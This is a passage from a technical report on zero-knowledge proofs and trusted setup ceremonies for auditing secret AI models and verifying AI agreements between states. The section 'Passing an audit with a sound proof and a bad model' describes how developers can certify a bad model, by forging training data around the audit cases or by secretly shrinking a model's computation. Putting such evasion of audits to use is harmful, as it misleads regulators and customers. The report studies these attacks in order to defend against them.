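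## Which proofs about AI models rely on a setup and how large it must be

A proof about an AI model needs a trusted setup ceremony if its commitment scheme does. Some systems use KZG, which needs one. The public provers that handle models with billions of parameters mostly use Hyrax-style commitments, which have no trapdoor and so need no ceremony.

The table lists the main systems. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected most of the figures from the developers for *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and also ran six provers themselves. The entry on EZKL, which turns a trained model into a circuit, comes from the experiment by South and colleagues. The entries on ZKML, a compiler for Halo 2 circuits, and on the training design in the last row come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. Machines and numerical precision differ between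 entries, so the times can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Statement proved | Largest model | Commitment | Trapdoor | Proof size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL | One run | 250,000 parameters | Halo 2, with KZG or an inner-product argument | Only with KZG | – | 2,781 s |
| ZKML | One run | GPT-2, 81 million | Halo 2, as above | Only with KZG | – | About 1 hour |
| ZkAudit | A training step, then any agreed property | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | Halo 2, as above | Only with KZG | – | 47.5–328.3 s per image |
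| ZKTorch | One run | Two layers of width 8,192, as tested | KZG on BN254 | Yes | 14.9 KB | 400 s |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | Gemma 3, 270 million | KZG variant on BN254 | Yes | 12.7–18.1 MB | 0.7–0.9 s per token |
| zkLLM | One run | 13 billion | Hyrax-style on BLS12-381 | No | Under 200 KB | 803 s for 2,048 tokens |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | Hyrax-style on BLS12-381 | No | – | Up to 249 s |
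| Frontier-training design | Sampled training steps | 405 billion, planned | Merkle trees (Poseidon and SHA-256) | Only with a Groth16 wrapper | About 200 KB | About 7 hours per full step on 1,024 GPUs, estimated |

Three of the systems use Halo 2, so an auditor has to find out which version produced a given proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' ZkAudit can take its KZG string from Perpetual Powers of Tau.

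A review by Scaramuzza and colleagues lists a transparent setup among five properties that matter when choosing a proof system for AI. They later built an audit framework and tested it with EZKL and with Groth16 proofs from snarkjs.

ZKML took about an hour to produce a proof for GPT-2, while zkGPT, published in 2025, takes 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, on one GPU. Xia and colleagues do not list the commitment scheme of Attestable's system. The scheme can't be inferred from the proof size of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, since DeepProve's proofs are also megabytes long even though it uses KZG.

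#### What the trapdoor buys

Xia and colleagues ran one prover, Expander, with three commitment schemes on a single transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats many times. With KZG, which needs a ceremony, the proof was 877 KB and took 14.2 seconds to generate, compared with 939 KB and 13.5 seconds with Hyrax, which doesn't need one. Using KZG therefore shortened the proof by 7% but did not speed up proving. Commitments and openings took at most 5.5% of the proving time, and the rest of the proof is the same under either scheme.

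The hash-based scheme Orion cut proving time to 9.3 seconds but made the proof about seven times as long. Orion also used a smaller field, so the scheme alone may not explain the difference. Xia and colleagues found no public hash-based prover that could run a large language model from end to end. The large-model provers without a trapdoor therefore rely on discrete logarithms, which a quantum computer could solve.

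zkLLM and VeriLoRA are also exposed to the number field sieve, because they use Hyrax on BLS12-381 instead of on an ordinary curve.

In the public release of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the proof was not tied to the weight values, and it still passed after they changed the weights. That release also lacks Fiat-Shamir, so the prover and verifier must interact live.

### How sum-check reduces what the developer commits to

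PLONK's polynomials encode values for every gate in the circuit. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, although the two matrices and their product have only three million entries in total. The sum-check protocol lets the developer prove that the product is correct without committing to the results of the individual multiplications.

Suppose a neuron multiplies the weights 3, 1, 4, 2 by the inputs 2, 5, 1, 3 and adds the products. The total is 21, or 4 in the 17-element field. The developer commits to the eight numbers and proves the total as follows:

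- It splits each list in half and draws a line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. The weights become 3 + X and 1 + X, and the inputs become 2 − X and 5 − 2X.
- It multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the auditor the polynomial 11 + 2X − 3X².
- The auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 11 + 10 = 21 = 4. The auditor then picks a random number, say 2, where the polynomial equals 3.
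- Setting X to 2 leaves the weights 5, 3 and the inputs 0, 1. The developer now has to prove that 5 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3.
- In the next round it sends (5 − 2Y) × Y = 5Y − 2Y². The values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, as required. The auditor picks 4, where the polynomial equals −12 = 5.
- Each list has shrunk to one number, 14 for the weights and 4 for the inputs. The developer opens its two commitments to prove these values, and the auditor checks that 14 × 4 = 56 = 5.

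A developer who claims a false total has to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at at most two of the 17 points. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds.

The developer can often avoid committing to the inputs as well. The inputs of one layer are the outputs of the layer before, so the developer can prove the number 4 with another sum-check on that earlier layer. GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol, repeats this step back to the model's input. The developer then commits mainly to the weights and to the values that go through lookup tables, such as those it rounds. With KZG, the string needs one power for each number in the longest commitment, so this saving shortens the string.

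### The string that GPT-2 needs

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights in 12 layers. In one run on a 32-token prompt, each layer passes on 768 numbers per token.

The layers use about 85 million weights once per token, which gives 2.7 billion multiplications. Comparing tokens with each other and scoring the possible next words brings the total to 2.8 billion.

Each layer also produces about 13,000 numbers per token that the developer has to round or look up:

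- 2,304 queries, keys and values, which the model uses to compare tokens.
- 768 attention scores, counted before and after the model turns them into proportions.
- 1,536 numbers in the attention output, before and after its last matrix.
- 6,144 numbers in the hidden layer, before and after its activation function.
- 768 outputs of that hidden layer.
- 1,536 numbers from two normalisation steps.

Over 12 layers and 32 tokens, this comes to 5 million. If rounding required five committed numbers for each, the total would be 25 million, still only a fifth of the number of weights.

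At one power per multiplication, plain PLONK would need 2.8 billion powers, five times as many as Perpetual Powers of Tau contains. Groth16 would need a string for ten times as many multiplications as that ceremony supports. With sum-check, the longest commitment is to the 124 million weights, which fit in a string of 2²⁷ powers.

| String | Curve | Powers | KZG commitments needed for GPT-2's weights |
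|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, longest | BLS12-381 | 32,768 | About 3,800 |
| Zcash Powers of Tau | BLS12-381 | 4.2 million | 30 |
| Aztec Ignition | BN254 | 100.8 million | 2 |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | BN254 | Over 530 million | 1 |

Ethereum's longest string is about 3,800 times too short to commit to all the weights at once. Of the strings in the table, only Perpetual Powers of Tau is long enough, and it uses the curve that the Ethereum Foundation has told people to treat as insecure.

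The developer can cut the weights into equal pieces, as PLONK does with its quotient polynomial, and commit to each. Sum-check ends with one value of the weight polynomial at a random point. The auditor can combine the pieces' commitments, using multipliers computed from that point, and check a single opening for all of them. With Zcash's string, the 30 commitments take 1.4 KB, so switching from BN254 barely lengthens the proof.

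Even Ethereum's string would work, though it would require 182 KB of commitments and about 3,800 point multiplications by the auditor. Hyrax on the same curve would need about 11,000 points, or 535 KB, and each opening would take about 360 KB. An auditor who can accept files of that size gains little from relying on a ceremony.

Halo 2 shortens the string differently. It arranges the computation in a grid and commits to each column separately, so the string only has to be as long as the number of rows. Lookup tables set a minimum length, because a table normally has to fit in those rows. The rounding method of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues uses a table of 2²ᴺ entries for N-bit numbers. For 12-bit numbers, that is 16.8 million entries, four times the length of Zcash's string, even for a tiny model.

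An audit with many test cases uses the same weights each time but produces new intermediate values. After about 25 prompts of 32 tokens, the intermediate values outnumber GPT-2's weights. A thousand prompts produce 5 billion of them, which would fill ten commitments on the longest string. Xia and colleagues measured the same effect when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with VeriLoRA. As the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the time to open the weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

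The length of the string does not rule out larger models, because their weights can be split across several commitments. With Perpetual Powers of Tau, 25 commitments would cover 13 billion weights, and about 765 would cover 405 billion. Memory is a tighter limit. DeepProve needed 260 GB of RAM for a 270-million-parameter model and 1,024 tokens, and it failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

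### A design for proving frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check the training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The proposal is a design with cost estimates and thirteen open problems. One is that nobody had yet proved a full language model's backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Earlier systems prove a rounded version of the computation instead.

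The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The auditor commits to a random seed.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of values in each layer at every step, and the developer links the roots into a public chain. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between machines.
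3. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
4. The developer reruns those steps and uses a zkVM to prove that the sampled values agree with the published roots.

The proofs are STARKs, which need no trapdoor. Their security argument assumes that the developer cannot change the data behind the Merkle roots, and it treats the hash as perfectly random. It also assumes that the seed stays hidden until the chain is complete and that nobody can forge the auditor's signature. It does not cover a developer who colludes with the maker or operator of the network device.

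Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention Groth16 as an optional outer layer and note that it would not make the inner proofs sounder. It would require a trusted setup and would only shorten a proof of about 200 KB, which an auditor can already check on a laptop.

Sampling limits the design's security far more than its cryptography does. If the developer cheated in 1% of the steps, a sample of 1,000 steps would miss the cheating 0.0043% of the time. If it changed only one step out of 100,000, the change would go undetected 99% of the time. One altered step matters little for a legal limit on total computation, the use that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put first, but it could matter for a rule that bans certain training data.

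A full proof of one training step has about 26 trillion constraints. If each required a power of τ, the string would have to be 49,000 times as long as the one from Perpetual Powers of Tau. The zkVM instead divides the work into segments of about a million processor cycles and merges their proofs. A KZG-based system could do the same with a short string, so even proving training at this scale would not require a ceremony larger than any held so far.

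### Passing an audit with a sound proof and a bad model

A developer can also cheat without breaking the proof system. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who sees the test cases before committing to the weights can certify a bad model, even if the proof is perfectly secure.

In one example, an insurer wants to deny claims. It puts the audit cases into its training data with the correct answers, surrounds each one with nearly identical cases labelled "deny", and trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree answers every audit case correctly and denies almost everything else. A proof of correct training does not reveal the cheating, because the insurer did train the model correctly, but on forged data.

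In one experiment the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair in the audit, although in use it based its decisions almost entirely on sex. The forged training data also passed Welch's t-test, which compares averages, after Luck and colleagues added extra copies of the audit cases.

In another attack, the developer doesn't need to know the audit data. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide any one record. If the developer enters a person's record many times, the noise is too weak to hide that person, but a proof that the developer followed the procedure is still valid.

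Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three are vulnerable to these attacks as described, three more are vulnerable if the audit uses public data, and three resist them.

Xia and colleagues describe a related gap in proofs of individual answers. A provider can choose weights that reduce a large model's computation to that of a much smaller one without changing the architecture or parameter count. Every proof still passes, although the customer is paying for a large model.

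To guard against forged data, Luck and colleagues require the developer to commit first, as Liang and colleagues do. They also calculate how far a test score can differ from the model's true accuracy. By their bound, if a model passes 990 of 1,000 fresh cases, its true accuracy is at least about 93%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. An exact calculation gives a minimum of about 97.6%. To certify 99% accuracy, the auditor needs a higher pass mark or more cases.

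A developer who knows τ can make a KZG commitment to one model and later switch to another, so committing first is not enough to protect an auditor who relies on KZG. The audit also needs a sound ceremony.

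## What a bad setup can and cannot reveal about a secret model

A bad setup can hurt either side of an audit. A developer who knows the trapdoor can forge a proof and get an auditor to certify a model that failed its tests. The developer's own risk is that its proofs will reveal the model's weights. The trapdoor doesn't help anyone extract weights from a zero-knowledge proof if the reference string the setup produces is well formed. A malformed string can leak private values, but the developer can detect it before making any proofs.

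### Why the trapdoor does not expose the weights

In the two-case audit from the Groth16 example, the public score was 1, and the private value k identified which case the model had passed. Without masking, the proof's three points encode 99, 100 and 72 if k is 1, and 9, 10 and 15 if k is 0.

An honest prover masks the first two numbers by adding random multiples of δ, which is 2 here. Suppose k is 1 and A draws 56 for both masks. Since 2 × 56 = 112 = 11, the first number becomes 99 + 11 = 9 and the second becomes 100 + 11 = 10. The verification equation then allows only 15 as the third number. The resulting proof, (9, 10, 15), is the same as the one for k = 0 with both masks at zero.

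Each masked proof is equally likely under either value of k. Someone who knew all five setup secrets and the discrete logarithms of the proof's points still could not tell from the proof which case the model passed. An attacker who breaks the curve in 2029 could therefore forge new Groth16 proofs but could not recover weights from old ones.

The masks protect A's private values only if B cannot predict A's random numbers. If B can predict the first mask, it can remove that mask and compare the result with what each guess at the private values would give. *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) opens with the example of Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency that relied on two published curve points. It became a US and international standard even though anyone who knew the number relating the points could predict its output.

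### What a malformed string can leak

Suppose B makes the string and replaces [δ]₁ with [0]₁ among the points that A uses for masking. The masks disappear, and the first point of the proof is [99]₁ or [9]₁, depending on k. B can compute both and see which one matches the proof. This crude version of the attack produces invalid proofs, so A would notice if its software checked each proof before sending it.

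Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, found a version that passes such a check. Their target was Pay-to-Sudoku, a program for selling puzzle solutions for bitcoin. The seller encrypts a solution and proves that the encrypted solution is correct, and the buyer then pays for the key. The buyer made the string because a false proof would cheat the buyer.

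Campanelli and colleagues considered three ways for a buyer to abuse this:

- The buyer could build the string for a different circuit that outputs the solution. This fails because the seller's software works out the circuit's polynomials itself.
- The buyer could choose τ so that t(τ) is zero. The resulting proof does reveal a private value, but it fails the seller's own check.
- The buyer could set nearly all the points in the proving key to zero, except those for one private value. This works, because the zeros satisfy every verification equation.

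In the program's circuit, each private value of this kind is 1 if a given cell contains a given digit and 0 otherwise. One part of the proof is therefore either zero or a point that the buyer recognises. By guessing one of the nine digits, the buyer has a one-in-nine chance of learning the cell's content without paying.

Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* explains that the software did not check that certain points were non-zero. Zcash used a related proof system, but its parameters were not vulnerable because the ceremony's transcript guarantees they have the right form.

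The same attack on an AI audit could expose a weight. B would receive a curve point hiding the product of the weight and a number B knows. A weight rounded to 12 bits has only 4,096 possible values, so B could try them all.

### Which guarantees can survive a malicious string

Bellare and colleagues asked which properties a proof system can keep when an attacker makes the string. They also considered a weaker kind of secrecy, witness indistinguishability, meaning B cannot tell which of two valid witnesses A used.

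| With an honest string | With an attacker's string | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Soundness | No |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong "knowledge" assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption about pairing groups |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if any ordinary system with both properties exists |

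The impossibility result in the first row has a short proof. Take any claim, for example that A knows weights that match a certain commitment and pass B's tests. Let the simulator make a string and a proof of the claim without a witness, and check that proof:

- If the claim is true, the proof has to pass. Otherwise people could tell simulated proofs from real ones, and the system would not be zero-knowledge.
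- If the claim is false, the proof has to fail. Otherwise anyone could make a string with the simulator and use it to prove a false claim, and the system would not be sound under a malicious string.

Anyone could therefore find out whether the claim is true without A's help, so nobody would need a proof. No system can have both properties for claims that are hard to decide.

STARKs can be zero-knowledge without a trapdoor, and this does not contradict the result. Their security arguments treat the hash function as perfectly random and let the simulator choose some of the hash outputs. A real attacker cannot choose them, so the second step of the argument for this result does not apply to STARKs.

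### The check that a Groth16 developer runs

*Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (Fuchsbauer, 2018) proves that Groth16 belongs in the second row of the table without any change to its string or proofs. A only has to check the string once before using it. With the numbers from the two-case audit, the check goes as follows:

1. The generators and the points for α, β, γ and δ are not zero, and neither is [t(τ)/δ]₁. The last condition rules out a τ of 1 or 2, the positions of the two gates.
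2. The powers of τ are consistent in both groups. For instance, e([49]₁, [1]₂) equals e([7]₁, [7]₂).
3. β and δ are the same in both groups. For β, e([1]₁, [5]₂) equals e([5]₁, [1]₂).
4. The point for each private value matches the circuit. The value k enters both polynomials with the factor 3 − 2X, so A computes [3 − 2 × 7] = [−11] in both groups. It then checks that e([57]₁, [2]₂) equals e([−11]₁, [5]₂) + e([3]₁, [−11]₂). Both sides hide 13.
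5. The points for the quotient are correct. Here e([15]₁, [2]₂) equals e([30]₁, [1]₂).
6. The verification key contains the same δ and the right product of α and β, and its points for public values pass a test like the one in step 4, with γ in place of δ.

The fourth step would catch a repeat of the Sudoku attack. If B had replaced [57]₁ with zero, the left side would hide 0 and the right side 13. A must use its own copy of the circuit for this step. Like a contributor to a ceremony, it must also confirm that every point belongs to the correct group.

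Verifying a string one equation at a time takes far longer than making a proof. Campanelli and colleagues estimated that checking the string for the Sudoku program, which has about 115,000 constraints, would take more than an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds to make the proof. At their 4.5 milliseconds per equation, checking the 2²⁷ powers in a KZG string for GPT-2 would take about a week. Combining the equations with random multipliers, as in the check of a ceremony's transcript, can make verification faster than producing a single proof.

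Campanelli and colleagues preferred a lighter check, mainly that certain points are not zero. This check guarantees only witness indistinguishability, and they redesigned the payment protocol to rely only on that property. *WI Is Not Enough* later presented an attack on the repaired scheme, so A has good reason to run the full check.

#### Why the check is enough

Fuchsbauer's proof assumes that nobody can produce the points [1]₁, [s]₁ and [s²]₁, along with [1]₂ and [s]₂, without knowing s. Under this assumption, whoever made a string that passes the check must have known τ, and applying the assumption again shows that they also knew δ. They might not know α, since they could have got the point for α by hashing a phrase. Fuchsbauer therefore built a simulator that needs only τ and δ. The maker of the string could have run this simulator without A, so they learn nothing new from A's proofs.

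The assumption cannot be tested the way strong Diffie-Hellman can, but Fuchsbauer shows that it holds in the generic group model, even for attackers who can hash to points. The definition of zero knowledge used here also leaves out attackers who start with other information related to the secret, which is why Campanelli and colleagues call it somewhat weak. B might well have such information, for example from using A's model as a customer.

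Witness indistinguishability means that a proof looks the same whichever valid witness the prover used, and it needs no assumption once the string has passed the check. It gives no protection for a Sudoku with a single solution, because there is only one witness. It protects a model better, because countless sets of weights share one 32-byte hash. The proof looks the same for every such set that passes the tests, so it cannot reveal which one is A's.

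Fuchsbauer obtained similar results for four other proof systems. The one Zcash first used needs four extra points to make its string checkable. If all six participants in Zcash's 2016 ceremony had been malicious, they could have created money, but Fuchsbauer argues informally that payments would still have been anonymous, provided that users verified the parameters.

### What a commitment to the weights reveals

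Besides the proof, A publishes a commitment to the weights, which can leak information even if the setup was perfect. In the KZG example, A committed to the weights 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 with the point [23]₁. Anyone can guess a set of weights, compute its commitment from the public string, and check whether it equals [23]₁.

Guessing a whole secret model this way is infeasible, since even a model with 250,000 weights of 12 bits each has 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. But someone with a stolen file can confirm that it is the audited model, and a competitor can find out whether A's secret model is an unmodified copy of a public one.

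Small changes are also visible. If A raises the fifth weight from 17 to 18, the commitment becomes [38]₁. The two commitments differ by [15]₁, which is the string's entry for the fifth position. For the 250,000-weight model, an observer who suspects that a single weight changed can try all of the roughly two billion combinations of position and amount on an ordinary computer. Normal retraining changes most of the weights, so the observer would learn only that the model is different.

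#### Blinding

A can prevent such tests by adding a random multiple of a polynomial that is zero at every weight's position, which leaves the weights unchanged. Here that polynomial is (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 5), which equals 720 = 13 at τ = 7. If A draws the random number 10, the commitment becomes [23 + 10 × 13]₁ = [52]₁. For every possible guess at the weights, exactly one random number now gives [52]₁, so a guesser learns nothing from the test, even if they know τ. This method requires one more power of τ in the string.

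However, one random number is not enough once the proof opens the polynomial. Suppose the proof opens the blinded polynomial at 8, where it equals 77. Someone who guesses the right weights can compute the unblinded value, 26, and work out that A's random number was 10. They can then recompute [52]₁ and confirm the guess. A therefore needs one random number for the commitment and another for each opening. PLONK follows this rule, using two random numbers for a polynomial opened at one point and three for a polynomial opened at two.

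This matters most when A uses one commitment for many proofs. Each opening of an unblinded commitment at a new point gives a linear equation in the weights, so 250,000 openings are enough to solve for all 250,000 weights. A company that attached a proof to every answer its model gave could publish that many within days. The company can avoid this by making a freshly blinded commitment for each proof and proving that the new commitment contains the same weights as the original. Short proofs do not hide secret inputs by default, a problem that *Chosen-Instance Attack* (Mohnblatt, 2024) examines.

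Blinding also fails if τ is a root of the blinding polynomial. Suppose B makes the string and chooses τ = 5, where the polynomial is zero. The powers [1], [5], [25], [24] and so on pass every pairing check, but A's commitment is [17]₁, the fifth weight with no blinding, and B can find that weight by trial and error. A must therefore compute the blinding polynomial's value at τ in hidden form and reject the string if it is [0]₁.

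A plain hash, like an unblinded KZG commitment, lets anyone who guesses the hidden data check whether the guess is right. A can prevent this by hashing a long random number together with the weights. B should do the same with the test cases, since an outsider might otherwise check whether they match a known set of questions.

### How A and B can divide the work

B does not need to trust any other contributor once it has contributed its own secret and deleted it. For Groth16, B has to do this in both phases. A can keep its weights secret without trusting that anyone deleted their secret, but it has to check the final string, use good random numbers and blind its commitments. With KZG, A should commit after B's contribution, because the commitment depends on τ.

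| Who made the string | Can A forge proofs? | Can the string leak A's weights if A checks it? | Whom must a customer trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No | A |
| B alone | No, unless A obtains B's secret | No | B |
| A and B | No, unless A obtains B's secret | No | B |
| B and many others | No, unless A obtains everyone's secrets | No | B or any other contributor |

A also has a reason to contribute. If B made the string alone, B could forge a proof that A's committed model failed a safety test. When both contribute and delete their secrets, neither can forge a proof against the other.

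Customers and regulators who did not take part can repeat A's check, but it does not show that anyone deleted a secret. Wang and colleagues note that quantum computers could in theory prove that data was deleted in certain settings, but B has no way to do this for a secret on an ordinary computer.

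## Who could run a setup for audits shared by rival developers or states

An auditor that only needs to convince itself can make the string alone. It keeps τ secret from the developer, and the developer checks the string before making any proofs. This takes about as much work as one contribution to a ceremony.

If an auditor runs the setup alone, the proof convinces only that auditor, since the auditor could have forged it. Suppose a regulator approves a model this way and the developer shows the same proof abroad. A foreign regulator can't rule out that its counterpart gave the setup secret τ to the developer. A domestic court couldn't rule out forgery either if the regulator produced a proof that the model had failed.

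Several auditors, say five, could each make a reference string. The developer would commit to the weights and intermediate values under every string, hash all the commitments together to get the challenges, and run a single sum-check. Each auditor would check the openings under its own string. The developer would repeat only the commitments and openings. An outsider who checks the openings under all five strings gets the same guarantee as from a ceremony, because a forger would need all five secrets. With Groth16, the developer would have to make five complete proofs.

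A ceremony gives every auditor this protection with one reference string and one proof. Holding one matters only when several parties who distrust each other must accept the same proof.

### The coordinator and the contributors

The coordinator learns no secrets, so even a rival can do the job without endangering soundness, as long as the parties keep their own copies of the files and check that the final transcript includes their contributions.

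Neglect is more likely than sabotage. PSE reports that its ceremony team had only two people, who relied on informal discussions, and that this led to poor planning, unclear responsibilities and sometimes duplicate work. The team has stopped developing new features, but it still coordinates new contributions to Perpetual Powers of Tau through a chat channel. More than 15 phase 2 ceremonies have used its software, p0tion. A permanent organisation could take over this work with a small staff.

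Choosing the contributors is harder, because the guarantee depends on them. The table compares six candidates.

| Candidate | What it could gain by forging | Whom its contribution reassures | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Approval for a model that failed its tests | The developer itself, and anyone who thinks competitors would not help each other cheat | All developers may want to deceive the same regulators |
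| National AI security institutes | An advantage for their own country's developers | Their own governments and allies | An intelligence agency may keep the secret |
| A treaty body | Little for itself | States that cannot contribute on their own | A member state may infiltrate its staff |
| Standards organisations | Little for the organisation, but perhaps much for a member | Companies that make and buy the software | One member may dominate the work |
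| Universities | Little | Researchers and the public | Weak defences against state hackers, and dependence on government money |
| An open public ceremony | Depends on who takes part | Participants and the people who trust them | Fake identities, shared software and files too large for most people |

No candidate has every party's trust, but a ceremony doesn't need one that does. A contribution that one party considers worthless does no harm to the others. Norway and China could distrust all of each other's contributors and still rely on the same string if both countries had contributed to it.

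Scaramuzza and colleagues assume that the auditor has no incentive to forge proofs. That assumption is reasonable for a bank and its auditing company, but a state might want to forge a proof that a foreign competitor's model had failed. The developers should therefore contribute to the setup too. Scaramuzza and colleagues also trust the setup authority only if the public can observe the ceremony, and they cite the ceremony in the audit documents.

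Standards organisations are better suited to writing the rules than to supplying the secrets, but they have been slow to deal with SNARKs. Lai (2025), in *Generic zk-SNARKs*, asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, to hold a two-hour session on general-purpose SNARKs. The Task Force declined. Lai pointed to other efforts, including ZKProof's working groups on the separate parts of a proof system.

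Universities have little to gain by cheating, and some already work on related problems. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a Cambridge-led centre that will study how parties who distrust each other can use cryptography to establish trust. The announcement does not mention setup ceremonies. A British government agency has funded the centre with £2.4 million, so a foreign state might count it as a British contributor.

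### Lessons from earlier shared secrets

The National Security Agency was in effect the only contributor to the random number generator Dual EC, so users had to trust that the agency did not know the number relating the two curve points. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes Dual EC as a standard that may have been good for its makers but not for others. It considers direct back doors unlikely in the newer post-quantum standards, because researchers and companies from many countries helped choose them. It also cites the US security community's plan to use those standards itself as further reassurance.

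That reassurance would be weaker for an SRS. A back door in a cipher may expose its makers if someone else finds it, but an SRS trapdoor helps only those who know it. A state could rely on a string to check its rivals and still want to be the only one that knows τ. Mixing in secrets from its rivals prevents it from holding τ alone.

Users who replace suspicious parameters with ones they generate themselves face the same problem. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) cites evidence that someone exploited Dual EC in practice. Juniper Networks had used Dual EC in its NetScreen routers with parameters it generated itself, and outside researchers concluded that an intruder had later replaced Juniper's point with another. Each verifier in an audit should therefore store a hash of the agreed string and reject any string that doesn't match, even if its software comes with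 a plausible replacement.

The same paper describes how people neglect transparency when it is optional. The US Digital Signature Standard recommends generating primes from a published random seed, so that others can check that nobody chose them maliciously, but people seldom publish the seeds. *Evaluation of Computational Approaches of Short Weierstrass Elliptic Curves for Cryptography* (2022) quotes Steve Lipner, one of the experts who reviewed the methods of NIST, the US standards agency, after the Dual EC affair. He said that NIST's standards should contain no constants whose origin it cannot explain. In a setup ceremony, the transcript records how the parameters were generated, so a treaty should require every party to keep a copy.

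#### The internet's root key

DNSSEC protects the internet's address book with digital signatures, which all depend on one root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has used this key in regular ceremonies at two secure buildings in the United States since 2010. Volunteers from several countries hold the physical keys to the safe deposit boxes that contain the smart cards, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must attend. ICANN publishes the script and streams the event.

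A setup ceremony could copy the root key ceremony's published script, video and mix of nationalities. But the root key volunteers only authorise the use of a secret that already exists inside special hardware. They add no secret of their own, so attending doesn't help someone who distrusts the hardware. The root key also has to be kept, so people must meet repeatedly to use it, and in February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Participants in a trusted setup destroy their secrets and never need to meet again.

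#### Equipment for inspecting warheads

Arms inspectors face a problem similar to that of rival AI developers. They want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, while the owner wants to hide the warhead's design. From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway developed a measuring device that shows only whether the object passes. The owner has to trust the device not to reveal secrets, and the inspector has to trust that its result is correct.

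One way to build such trust is to make several identical copies. If there are ten and one has a hidden fault, an inspector who picks one at random to use and takes the others apart has a nine in ten chance of finding it. This works for simple devices but becomes difficult for modern processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who tampers with a chip during design or manufacture.

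A setup ceremony requires no shared device. Each party uses a computer that it bought, programmed and guarded itself, and the others check only the points it outputs. If Sudria has put spyware on Norland's computer, Norland's contribution is worthless, but the other parties' own contributions still protect them.

### What proposals for AI agreements offer

Proposals for verifying international AI agreements mostly rely on tools other than succinct proofs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar quantities, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of the six needs an SRS. The paper's selected list of research problems includes chips, taps, sensors and small jointly secured computer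 clusters, but not setup ceremonies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "zero-knowledge" in a different sense. It proposes AI systems that would examine sensitive data and release only a non-sensitive result. Both sides would have to trust the AI system, which would also need to resist manipulation.

One reason to prefer other tools is the amount of computation zero-knowledge proofs require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that they require too much to check large training runs. He proposes that both sides agree on a neutral cluster they trust and rerun parts of the training there. Building such a cluster raises the warhead inspectors' problem again.

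Cankaya and colleagues use a method similar to a ceremony so that the two sides need not trust the same hardware. Their design would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an inspector can later ask the operator to account for any part of it. Each side brings its own processors, and optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. When the design needs random numbers, each side commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the device combines them. Neither the hashes nor the shared random numbers have a trapdoor.

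It is still unclear who should make a string that both sides accept. A ceremony would be a fairly low-risk way to try cooperating, because the participants reveal nothing about their models. Baker and colleagues suggest piloting their own proposals through voluntary commitments by companies and joint projects among national AI security institutes, and a ceremony could be part of either.

### A ceremony for three developers and two states

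Suppose Alder and Birch are AI developers in Norland, and Cedar is an AI developer in Sudria. The two states agree that developers may release a large model only if it passes certain safety tests. Each developer keeps its weights secret and publishes a proof that its model passed, which all three developers and both states must be able to accept.

Suppose three developers (Alder, Birch and Cedar) and two states (Norland and Sudria) each contribute a secret to the setup, and forging a proof requires all five secrets. Norland might help Alder forge a proof, and Birch might join in return for the same favour later, but the three would still lack Cedar's and Sudria's secrets. All three developers together would lack the secrets of both states. Each party is protected by its own contribution, so none has to judge whether the other four are honest.

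People outside the five have less protection. Norland and Sudria are rivals, but both might want to hide dangerous models from the rest of the world. The ceremony therefore also accepts contributions from the public. It could proceed as follows:

1. **The five parties agree on the rules.** They choose the proof system, the curve and the length of the string. On a curve such as BLS24-509, each point takes 64 bytes, so a string of 2²⁷ powers, enough for the weights of GPT-2, takes 8.6 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.
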